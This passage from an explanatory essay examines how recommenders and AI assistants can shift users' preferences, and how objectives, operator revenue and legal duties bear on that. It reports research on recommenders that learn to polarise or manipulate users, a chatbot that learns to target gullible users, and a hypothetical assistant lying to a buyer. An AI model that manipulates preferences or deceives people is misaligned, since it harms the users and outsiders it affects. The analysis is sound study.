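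A rough calculation shows how changing a user's tastes can increase clicks. If the strongly left-wing user's tastes never changed, 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that the recommender shows her seven left-wing articles, then eight right-wing ones, and that this raises her probability of clicking a left-wing article to 75%. If it then shows her 15 more left-wing articles, the expected total is 2.8 + 0.8 + 11.25, or almost 15 clicks.

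Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. This definition does not depend on what a machine intends, but the comparison it requires is hard to make outside a simulation.

A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had got the most clicks, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a safer one was about as good. The similar reward also suggests that an operator might lose little by forbidding the polarising strategy. However, they built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a recommender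 can learn to exploit such an effect if it exists, but not how easily a feed can polarise real readers.

### Whether looking less far ahead helps

Many rankers score items by the immediate reactions they predict, so they are less likely to show items that change users' preferences for the sake of later engagement. In the gossip example, a ranker that counted only the current visit would show the mix both times, because 5 is more than 3. Kasirzadeh and Evans blame the combination of planning ahead and defining success as engagement. They suggest that in a recommender made of several models, the model representing the user should not use reinforcement learning.

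Carroll and colleagues show that planning far ahead can give a system an incentive to influence a person's preferences. They consider a person who can have two sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If her long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best she could get without it, a system that maximises her reward at each moment will always change her preferences, provided it plans far enough ahead.

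But a ranker that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait whenever it gets the best immediate response, even if the clickbait gradually destroys the user's trust in the feed. A ranker that planned further ahead would take that loss into account, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

A short-sighted ranker can also change people without gaining from it. If gossip had been worth 6 to the user at the start, the ranker would have shown it because she liked it, and her tastes would have narrowed anyway. A ranker also may not stay short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that a system can behave as if it had no incentive to change its users until somebody changes the learning algorithm or how the system is trained. An operator that changes either one should recheck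 how the system affects people.

### Predicting and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that designers estimate these shifts before they launch a recommender, and train it to avoid the ones they have no reason to trust. The method has four steps:

1. A neural network reads which lists a user saw and what she chose, and produces a belief about her next preferences. Nobody can observe those preferences, so training checks whether the belief predicts her next choice, under an assumed rule for how people choose.
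2. The program simulates a new recommender. It shows the model of the user a list, draws a choice, adds that choice to her history and repeats. Many such runs predict how her preferences would change.
3. The program does the same with a recommender that shows random lists. This stands in for having no recommender, and Carroll and colleagues call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".
4. Training scores each item the user chooses in three ways: by her preferences at the time, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had with random lists.

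As in Vendrov and colleagues' recommender, an item's value is a weighted sum of its attributes, written u · x for a user with preferences u and an item x. The training objective is the expected total over time of

uₜ · xₜ + ν₁ (u₀ · xₜ) + ν₂ (uₜʳ · xₜ)

where u₀ stands for her initial preferences, uₜʳ for her preferences under random lists, and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much these count. An item that appeals to her only because the recommender has changed her scores badly on the second and third terms. In the gossip example, if random lists would have left her tastes broad and both weights are 1, showing gossip twice scores 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 and showing the mix twice scores 30. The mix wins whenever the two weights add up to more than one half.

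Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences were points on a circle. The users gradually adopted whatever preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. In some parts of the circle their choices were also more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The table gives average totals for recommenders that could train on the simulated users directly. The last column differs slightly from the sum of the others because of rounding.

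| Recommender | By preferences at the time (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender drove users' preferences into one small region. What they consumed there had roughly no value under their initial preferences. The one-step recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. The penalty kept them much closer to both reference points. It also cut the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but an operator might disagree. The rise in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because training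 with the penalty maximised that sum.

An operator would have to rely on a learned model of its users, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders using only the model. When they tested these on the simulated users, the one with the penalty scored 15.52 in total and the one without it scored 3.36. The model-based estimate for the recommender without the penalty was 7.17, about twice its actual score. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but an operator using such a model could underestimate the harm.

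No real people took part, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The method also needs a correct rule for how people choose, which can't be learned from their behaviour alone, though the method still worked with a moderately wrong rule in one test.

The choice of reference is a further weakness. A year of random videos would also change someone's preferences, and *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes that people form some of their preferences by using a recommender. There may therefore be no untouched preferences for the reference to recover. An outdated reference can also make a service worse. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics on her own. A system that relied on a model of her old tastes would still seldom recommend political articles.

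### Eight ways to judge the outcome

Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider what a system should maximise when preferences can change. In their main example, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. By his original preferences, each showing is worth −100. The first showing makes him a believer, and after that each one is worth +100 to him. If the system stops, he returns to his original preferences. Bob's original preferences are against ever seeing this material, even as a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see it, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences. A system that maximises total reward, scoring each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, will make him a believer if it looks at least three steps ahead.

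The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Which preferences count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Hers at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Can't help her improve on that course, and may still influence her |
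| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

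Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning resemble the real-time objective, because they add up engagement as it happens. RLHF is closer to the final objective, because raters judge a response after reading it.

A system that serves a person's initial preferences gains nothing by making the person easier to please. But if Bob starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he loses interest. Serving initial preferences can also lead people to abandon them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become one. If he then finds that he hates the life, the assistant will keep encouraging him, because his new preferences don't count.

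ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and the letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π qualifies only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ the person could come to have

where EU_θ is the expected total reward judged by θ, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that qualify, the system picks one that no other qualifying policy beats by some θ without doing worse by another. This allows influence that every version of the person would accept, such as lessons that a student welcomes beforehand and values afterwards. With Bob it allows nothing, because every conspiracy theory the system shows is a loss by his original standard.

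Bob's case also shows why avoiding both faults is so hard. If one set of preferences can override another, the system may gain by instilling the overriding set or by keeping the person from outgrowing it. But if any set can rule out an action, the system may do very little. Carroll and colleagues don't prove that a better ninth objective is impossible, and their examples are very small. They assume that the system knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change, and argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with that knowledge.

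### Telling welcome change from manipulation

The numbers from the gossip example also fit a different story. A listener prefers her usual mix of music to jazz, by 5 to 3. After an evening of jazz, she loves it, at 9, and finds the mix dull, at 1. She had always wanted to understand jazz, so most people would call this a change for the better. But any rule that uses only the numbers has to treat jazz and gossip alike. A system that judges by the user's initial tastes, or looks only one visit ahead, avoids both, while one that judges by the user's tastes at the time, or by their final tastes, steers them toward both. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's example. With a different story, the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable, so the mathematics may be unable to identify the right objective.

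Ashton and Franklin propose asking people what they want their own preferences to be. Someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, as with a guilty pleasure. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their preferences change, and usually welcome changes they bring about themselves by learning or gaining experience. A recommender that knew these things could help a listener who wants to like jazz, and leave alone the tastes of a user who doesn't want them changed.

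The calculation can include such preferences as a value the person places on the change itself. Suppose the listener, before she starts, would value becoming a jazz lover at 6. By her initial standard, two evenings of jazz are then worth 6 + 6 = 12, compared with 10 for the mix. If the other user would value becoming a gossip addict at −6, two visits of gossip are worth 6 − 6 = 0. In either case, the change is justified only if the person values it at more than 4. Carroll and colleagues' framework can't express such a value directly, because its reward functions don't evaluate moves from one set of preferences to another, but they suggest this as an extension.

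Manipulation is only one kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues say a system influences a person whenever her preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. By that standard, any good music teacher influences her pupils. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without her permission and at the expense of her autonomy. In their view, manipulation need not be hidden, so a feed can manipulate someone who knows exactly how it affects her.

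A workable definition is that a system manipulates a user when it makes a choice because of the effect on her preferences and she has not agreed to that effect. The first condition is adapted from the definition of user tampering, and it avoids asking whether a recommender acted "deliberately", which is an awkward word for such a system. It is met if the system would have acted differently had it been unable to affect her preferences. The definition also needs the condition about agreement because a jazz tutor who starts with the most accessible recordings meets the first condition too, but the tutor's pupil agreed to the change. Under this definition, a short-sighted ranker that narrows a user's tastes by accident isn't manipulating her, though it may do as much harm.

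Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask whether she is comfortable with that, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred. If these include a liking for 1970s musicals, she can say that the one she watched was an exception. The first suggestion needs reliable forecasts of how real people's preferences will change, but the 2022 method has produced such forecasts only for simulated users. Asking before every video would also be exhausting, so a service would do better to ask occasionally about a general direction, such as whether she wants to explore jazz this month.

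Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a loophole. People's preferences about their own preferences are more stable than their ordinary tastes, but a system might change these preferences too and then obtain consent. Alice's assistant did something similar when it soothed her worries about her health, which were her reason for wanting to resist fast food. A system could give priority to what people said before it began to influence them, but it might then hold them to views they had good reason to abandon.

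Edelman and colleagues want models of value to distinguish a change that someone would endorse on reflection from one produced by pressure or manipulation. A record of Alice's reasons would help the assistant tell which kind of change she made. It should order the food if she changed her mind because her doctor gave her good news, but remind her of her original request if her only reason is that the assistant told her not to worry.

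Until systems can tell such cases apart, a cautious rule would give a system no credit for satisfying a preference it created, unless the user asked for the change beforehand. The listener who asked to learn about jazz would still get jazz recommendations. Someone who would have loved jazz but never thought to ask might miss out, although she could discover it through a friend or her own searching.

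### Evidence from real users

Much of the evidence above comes from simulations. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) calls Russell's claim that click-maximising algorithms make people more predictable bold and surprising, and asks what supports it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, found mixed evidence that filter bubbles and rabbit holes exist, partly because researchers define them differently. Recommenders are also only one influence among several, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* notes that their effects are hard to separate from what people create, watch and share across different platforms.

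*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) uses a field experiment on a working platform to examine users' feeds and engagement after a temporary campaign. The share of celebrity content in the feed rose by a relative 1.1% to 1.7% for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, but barely changed for those who had seen the most. The study's preferred explanation is that the campaign gave the recommender more information about its users, which improved its matches and increased engagement afterwards. But if the campaign had given some users a new taste for celebrities, the recommender would have responded to their clicks in much the same way. The feed's contents alone therefore can't show whether θ changed or only the system's estimate of it.

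To tell whether a feed has changed people's preferences, researchers would have to measure those preferences outside the feed. They could randomly assign people to different feeds for several months, then have everyone choose from the same unpersonalised list of items. If the groups chose differently, the feeds must have changed their preferences, because the recommender would have had no part in the final choice. Experiments on political polarisation similarly vary people's feeds and then survey their attitudes. Researchers could test assistants by asking people about a decision before and after months of use, without the assistant present. They would also need to ask at the start which changes people hoped for, or they could not tell whether a shift was welcome.

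## Conflicts between the user, the operator and other people

An assistance game has one person and one reward. A real feed or assistant also has an operator that needs income, and it affects advertisers, creators and people who never use it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes recommenders as systems that must serve users, content producers, platforms and non-users at the same time. These groups' interests can conflict even when the system's estimate of what the user wants is exactly right.

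### A small weight on revenue

Suppose an operator chooses the option a with the highest value of

O(a) = wᵤ · U(a) + wᵣ · R(a) + wₑ · E(a)

Here U is the option's value to the user according to her considered preferences, R is the operator's revenue, and E is the effect on everyone else, negative if it harms them. A pure assistance objective sets wᵣ and wₑ to zero. The table uses invented numbers and sets wᵤ to 1 throughout.

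| Video | U | R | E | User only | wᵣ = 0.2 | wᵣ = 0.2, wₑ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar lesson | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Guitar review with shop links | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Clip mocking a beginner | 4 | 10 | −4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

With a revenue weight of 0.2, a point of benefit to the user counts five times as much as a point of revenue, yet the lesson drops from first place to last. Counting the harm to the beginner removes the clip, but the user then gets the review, which is still not the best video for her. If effects on others are ignored, a more profitable option b replaces the user's best option a whenever

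wᵣ > (U(a) − U(b)) / (R(b) − R(a))

The threshold is 1/8 for the clip and 1/6 for the review. A ranker with 500 candidates will often find one that is slightly worse for the user but much more profitable. Better knowledge of θ wouldn't help, because the values of U in the table are already correct.

The operator's financial interests don't always conflict with the user's. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* points out that subscription services need to keep their customers, and that news publishers may not intend to make money from their recommenders. Services funded by advertising often use separate recommenders for content and ads, so ad prices don't affect how videos are ranked, but a service can still show more ads to people who watch for longer.

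An operator could also set a revenue target instead of a weight. If it needs average revenue of 4 per video and refuses to show the clip, it can show the review a third of the time and the lesson otherwise, which gives the user an average benefit of 4.67. With a weight of 0.2, it would show her the review every time, so her benefit would be 4 and the operator would earn twice what it needs. A target lets the operator stop reducing her benefit to earn more once it has covered its costs, though its owners can always raise the target.

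Any weighted sum also requires somebody to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. The food-donation service that Stray and colleagues describe avoided this by using a Borda count, in which each group's model ranks the options and an option gets more points for a higher rank. Suppose a delivery could go to one of three charities at different distances. The drivers rank them from nearest to farthest, the recipients rank them in the reverse order, and the donors put the middle one first and the farthest second. With two points for first place and one for second, the middle charity wins with four points, against three for the farthest and two for the nearest. But the count ignores how strongly each group feels, and whoever decides which groups get a vote has a large influence on the result.

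### Incentives or user models

One explanation for feeds that serve people badly is that operators could improve them but would lose money by doing so. The short-video platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* earns money from advertising and from commissions on sales and on gifts to live-streamers. All three depend on how much people use the app, and the platform's business goals determine the weights in its ranking score. On this view, better user models would mostly help such a company hold people's attention.

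The other explanation is that operators don't know what people want, and would misjudge it even if they had no reason to exploit users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the operator cares only about its users and still makes its content too moreish. A public broadcaster with no advertising could make the same mistake, and on this view a company that gave up its advertising income would still recommend many of the same videos.

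Both can be true at once, so they are hard to test separately. Suppose the ranker in the guitar example wrongly estimates that the mocking clip is worth 6 to the user, because people tend to watch such clips to the end.

- With the wrong estimate and a revenue weight of 0.2, the clip wins.
- If the operator drops revenue but keeps the wrong estimate, the clip still wins, by 6 to 5.
- If it corrects the estimate but keeps the revenue weight, the clip still wins, by 6 to 5.6.
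- Only if it does both does the user get the lesson.

An experiment that fixed only the incentives or only the user model would show no improvement here. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups: one with the current ranker, one with revenue and engagement removed from the ranker's goals, one with a better user model, and one with both changes. They would have to judge all four by something outside the ranking, such as whether people were glad the next day about what they had watched. A large gain from changing the goals alone would favour the first explanation, and one from the better model alone would favour the second.

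Evidence from company records would be easier to get. If a company repeatedly found changes that users preferred on reflection but rejected them because of the cost, incentives would be the main obstacle. If it accepted the cost and the changes didn't help, the problem would be its understanding of users. Comparing advertising-funded services with subscription or public ones is easier still, but their audiences and content differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

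The incentive explanation probably deserves priority in practice, because the operator decides whether to pay for better evidence about its users and how to use it. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to identify gullible users, which shows that a better user model can serve a bad objective. That is a reason to fix incentives first, but it doesn't show that fixing them would be enough.

### A campaign for sleep

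The experiment on the short-video platform, which has more than 400 million daily users in China, tested what happens when an operator adds something for users' benefit to a ranker that otherwise optimizes for engagement. For about a week from April 29, 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep.

For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the ranker added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder videos between 1 and 5 a.m. It removed the bonus once a reminder had appeared in the user's feed. In a comparison of 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others, about 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

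Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group, and total use by 2.18%. Among people who received a reminder only because of the bonus, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%. The effect shrank after the campaign, but late-night use in the treated group was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Use did not change among people who never opened the app at night, nor did the time spent on live streams, which the bonus didn't affect.

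The random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the increase, but how it did so is less certain. The study attributes the increase to what the recommender learned from people's responses to the reminders. The share of games in the feed's recommendations rose by about 4% and the share of books fell by about 2.4%, and both changes lasted for the following eight weeks. But celebrity entertainment itself rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06% of recommendations during the campaign. For someone shown 400 videos a day, that is roughly one more celebrity video every eight days. People also watched a larger share of what the feed offered in almost every category, so the recommender may have got better at choosing videos within categories. Even so, an effect this large from a single short video is surprising enough to need replication.

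*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes the campaign's result as a better match between the feed and people's latent preferences. This description assumes that what people watched at three in the morning was what they wanted, although the campaign was meant to help people who were staying up too late. A system with an assistance objective would need to know whether they were glad to have stayed up before it counted the extra viewing as a success.

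The experiment doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The company left engagement as the ranker's main goal, which fits the first, and the ranker apparently responded to late-night viewing by offering more of the same, which fits the second. The company also had mixed motives, since it hoped to improve its image and to keep tired users from eventually leaving. An operator that does want people to sleep should measure late-night use for weeks after a campaign, because the number of reminders shown would have made this one look like a success.

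### Creators who adapt to the reward

A ranker also changes what people make, as clickbait showed. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook changed several of its recommenders to take account of "meaningful social interactions", which Stray and colleagues call an explicit proxy for well-being. They thought the effects could be large because Facebook has so many users, but no information about the outcomes had been published when they wrote in 2021.

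A hypothetical example shows how such a proxy can go wrong. A cook can post either a recipe or a claim that everybody makes rice wrong. 10% of viewers like the recipe and 1% comment on it, while 4% like the claim and 6% comment on it. If likes and comments both count as 1, the recipe scores 0.11 and the claim 0.10. If the operator decides that conversation is good for people and counts a comment as 5, the recipe scores 0.15 and the claim 0.34. The cook will then lose her audience unless she starts arguments, even though her viewers want the same things as before.

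When creators adapt to a recommender's new weights, they also change what can be inferred about a reader from a comment. Suppose that 80 of 100 posts with long comment threads are friendly conversations. If creators respond to the new weights by adding 100 posts designed to start arguments, the friendly share falls from 80% to 40%. A user model trained on the old data will still treat a long thread as a good sign. A fixed user model can't allow for this, because creators change their behaviour when the recommender changes its policy.

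An ordinary live test is likely to miss how creators respond to a new ranking. If 1% of users get the new ranking, creators still get 99% of their audience through the old one and have little reason to change. An operator could instead change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly see one another's posts, and wait long enough for creators there to notice.

Creators also have interests. Stray and colleagues describe Spotify's recommender as essentially a two-sided market, in which artists and listeners must both be satisfied or neither will stay. Because a few stars tend to take most of the attention, the company has discussed defining a "fair" playlist as one with songs by artists at different levels of popularity. A listener may enjoy such a playlist slightly less in the moment but may benefit over several years if it keeps more musicians in business. A system that optimizes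 only for her next few songs can't take that benefit into account.

### People outside the conversation

A system can affect people who do not use it. Stray and colleagues mention driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods. An assistant that acts for someone can harm other people more directly.

Suppose an assistant is selling a user's bicycle and could invent a rival offer. If the buyer believes the lie, the user gains 40. If the buyer finds out, which has a 10% chance of happening, he walks away and she loses 100. The lie is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26 to her on average, so an assistant that counts only her proceeds will tell it. This calculation leaves out the buyer's loss unless the user cares about it herself. If sellers' assistants lie like this often enough, buyers' assistants will learn to ignore every claim of a rival offer. Honest sellers who really have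 one will then struggle to convince anyone, even though each assistant was serving its own user. This is a good argument for a fixed rule against lying to the other side.

Automated messages create a different problem because they take almost no effort to send. Suppose an assistant emails 500 strangers to find one who can save its user an hour of work. The effort of writing to them all herself would have stopped her. If each recipient spends 30 seconds on the message, together they lose 250 minutes. Even if their time counts for only a quarter as much as hers, their loss is equivalent to 62.5 minutes of her time, which is more than the hour she saves.

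Effects on public debate are harder to measure. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* gives the example of entertaining content that satisfies people now and informative content that benefits them later, and suggests that informed users may also be valuable to society. A user's own reward will hardly reflect that social value, because one person's reading makes so little difference to an election. In the eight weeks after the sleep campaign, the share of current affairs in treated users' feeds was about 1.3% lower than in the control group's, although nobody had set out to reduce it.

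Twitter tried to measure the health of public conversation directly. According to Stray and colleagues, one version of its measures covered shared attention, shared reality, variety and receptivity, and researchers built a prototype from human-labelled examples. They warn that models trained to detect toxic language can misjudge posts with racial and gender bias. An operator that gave such a measure a large weight in its ranking would also be deciding what good political discussion looks like for everyone on its platform. That seems a worse risk than using the measure only to notice when a change has done harm.

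### How OpenAI ranks the parties

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions instead of weighing interests against one another. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules and system messages, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally default guidelines. The developer is the business that builds a product on the model, and is usually the product's operator. An instruction that conflicts with a higher one doesn't apply. By default, outsiders can't give instructions, so the assistant treats a command in a web page or quoted email as information.

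This is the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and clarity about what the assistant can do. The company's summaries mention no change to the order of authority.

A ranking gives different results from a weighted sum. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop has told its assistant to steer customers towards its own products, and the assistant does so even when a customer asks for a competitor's. Under a weighted sum, the assistant would do as she asks if the competitor's product were good enough for her, but under the ranking it follows the shop's instruction however much she would gain. In another example, the operator's instruction protects the user's longer-term interest. A maths tutor has been told to give hints, so it gives another hint when a student demands the full solution.

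The most troubling example involves a bot called Fred, whose developer doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. Honesty is a default in the Model Spec that a developer can override with an explicit instruction, although OpenAI adds that misleading people may break its separate usage policies.

OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose business in an open market. That is plausible for a recipe app that won't discuss sport, since users notice the restriction at once and can go elsewhere. It is much less plausible when users can't see the instructions, because a customer who never learns that a cheaper product exists has no reason to leave.

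The company is stricter about its own revenue. A root rule called "No other objectives" forbids the assistant from pursuing revenue or selling upgrades for OpenAI or other language model providers. If someone with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the assistant should compare the plans and say that the free one may be enough. In the weighted sum, this sets wᵣ to zero for OpenAI's revenue, but a developer's revenue can still enter through the developer's instructions. The rule applies only to what the assistant aims at in a conversation, not to how OpenAI chooses between versions of a model, and the flattery in GPT-4o came from training. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully follow the document.

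The Model Spec tells the assistant to keep a user's longer-term goals in mind and to push back politely on requests that seem to go against her interests, while respecting her final decision. A root-level section added in October 2025, "Respect real-world ties", discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of its models to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". It didn't explain where the phrasing came from, so this doesn't prove that anyone trained the model for engagement. But the phrasing resembles clickbait, and it appeared in a model whose published rules already forbade it to pursue aims of its own.

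Particular rules protect people outside the conversation. By default, the assistant shouldn't mislead them. It should also prefer actions that disrupt them little, and it shouldn't message someone on its own initiative to settle a user's quarrel. A root rule bars political content designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups, though it allows a persuasive speech for a general audience. The honesty default would stop an assistant from inventing a rival bid for the bicycle on its own initiative. But a user's explicit instruction can override that default, so the default alone would not stop the lie if she asked for it.

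The assistant also doesn't weigh the public interest for itself. In a 2026 explanation of the document, OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". This is reasonable, because few people would trust an assistant that might abandon their instructions whenever it thought the public would gain. But it leaves the operator to prevent harms that build up over many small actions. A limit on how many strangers an assistant may email would deal with the 500 messages better than asking the assistant to judge each one.

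### Payment for a recommendation

Paid placement would bring the revenue weight back into an assistant's answers. Suppose one hotel is worth 10 to a user and pays the operator nothing, while another is worth 9 and pays a commission of 12. Under the formula used for the guitar videos, any revenue weight above 1/12, or about 0.08, makes the assistant recommend the second hotel. A feed shows several items, but an assistant may name only one hotel. It can also justify the choice with true and relevant facts, such as a short walk to the user's meeting, without mentioning that the other hotel is better overall.

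An operator could keep advertisements in a labelled space and produce the answer without any information about who has paid. Outsiders could check this by sending the same requests with and without a paying advertiser and comparing the answers. If the answers differed by more than they do between repeated runs, payment would be influencing them. An operator that shows advertisements in each conversation also earns more from long conversations and may come to prefer models that prolong them, which this check would not detect.

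### What legal duties could change

Legal duties could address different parts of this problem. If an operator has to disclose its main ranking parameters, outsiders can see that revenue affects the ranking and how much a comment counts compared with a like. But a weight is hard to interpret without its units, because measuring revenue in cents instead of dollars multiplies R by 100. To learn that the clip had outranked the guitar lesson, outsiders would also need the candidates and the predictions about each one.

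Requiring operators to offer a feed that doesn't use personal profiles would let people avoid a ranker that exploits data about them. But that feed would lack the data a ranker needs to find a guitar lesson for the one user who wants it. Since few people change a default, most would probably stay with the profiled feed unless the operator had to present the choice prominently.

A duty of loyalty would go further by requiring the operator to put the user's interests ahead of its own. In a strict form, the operator could consider revenue only when choosing between options that were equally good for her, so it would have to show her the lesson. A looser form might tolerate a loss of one point and allow the review. Either way, a court would need to establish what each video was worth to her. The operator could defend the clip with records showing that people like her watch such clips to the end,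 and the court could reject that defence only if it had better evidence of what she wanted.

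## Evidence that a recommender serves its users

People often click on what they want, so a recommender with an assistance objective and one that maximises engagement will make many of the same recommendations. To find out whether a recommender serves its users, researchers have to look at cases where the two objectives would lead to different results.

### What an assistance objective predicts

A recommender with an assistance objective should follow people's considered preferences when these differ from their clicks. To measure this, researchers could show people pairs of items they saw the day before and ask which one they were gladder to have seen. They would keep only the pairs in which the person chose the item with lower predicted engagement, and count how often the recommender agrees with the person. Including every pair would make an engagement ranker look better than it is. If clicks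 and considered preferences agree on 150 of 200 pairs, a ranker that always follows clicks gets 75% of the pairs right, but none of the 50 that distinguish the two objectives.

If a recommender serves its users, they should also use it less when they would be better off leaving. Researchers could test this by asking people at the start when and for how long they want to use the app, then counting the minutes inside and outside those limits. A fall in total use wouldn't be enough evidence, because a dull feed has the same effect. If someone wants half an hour a day and spends 50 minutes, the recommender should cut the extra 20 minutes but not the other 30, although an engagement objective wouldn't reward it for cutting any.

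Users' tastes should not drift towards whatever is easiest to satisfy, which would be an induced preference shift. To test for this, researchers could ask people to choose from an unpersonalised list before and after several months with the feed. They would identify in advance which kinds of item earn the most engagement, then check whether people with the new feed come to pick more of these than a control group does. A change that someone had hoped for at the start would not count against the recommender.

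Nobody appears to have tested all of this on one recommender. Most experiments so far have been about the difference between what people click on and what they say they want.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For the study, 806 regular users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them first. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it, how it made them feel and, if it was political, whether it was hostile to the other side.

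The algorithm's tweets were rated 0.24 standard deviations (SD) more hostile than the latest tweets, a difference that would move an average tweet from the 50th to roughly the 59th percentile of hostility. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but they liked its political tweets less than the political tweets among the latest ones, by 0.18 SD.

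Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the latest tweets. At least for politics, then, the timeline that kept people on the site longer was not the one they said they wanted. Overall, though, people slightly preferred engagement ranking to the latest posts, which counts in its favour.

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to construct a "stated preference" timeline for each person. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, −1 if she didn't and 0 if she was indifferent. The timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline. However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on her own side, while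 attacks on her opponents remained about as common.

A variant broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random. It contained much less hostility than the engagement timeline, and it avoided showing people more content from their own side. The tie-break can make a large difference because a three-point scale produces many ties. Suppose someone wants to see 14 of the 20 tweets, and six of those 14 are hostile. Choosing ten of the 14 at random gives her 4.3 hostile tweets on average, while breaking ties against hostility gives her two. By her answers, both timelines are equally good. So an operator may be able to reduce hostility without overriding anything users said, although a finer scale might reveal that some users preferred the hostile tweets.

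Nobody used either of these timelines. The only evidence that people wanted the selected tweets is the same set of answers used to select them. People gave those answers on the spot and might have answered differently the next day. The pool of 20 tweets was also small. As Milli and colleagues note, people might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but such posts may have been rare in a pool that was half chosen for engagement. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

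X has changed its ranking since then. In April 2023 the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement. The code that X released in January 2026 still scores posts by predicted reactions, but these include negative ones such as muting and reporting. The audit's general concern therefore still applies, but its numbers may be out of date. Only a new audit could show whether the feed still favours angry political posts.

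### Feeds redesigned to reduce hostility

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested altered feeds on people using Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment had 9,386 participants and ran from September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the US presidential election. A browser extension sent the first few dozen posts in a participant's feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged.

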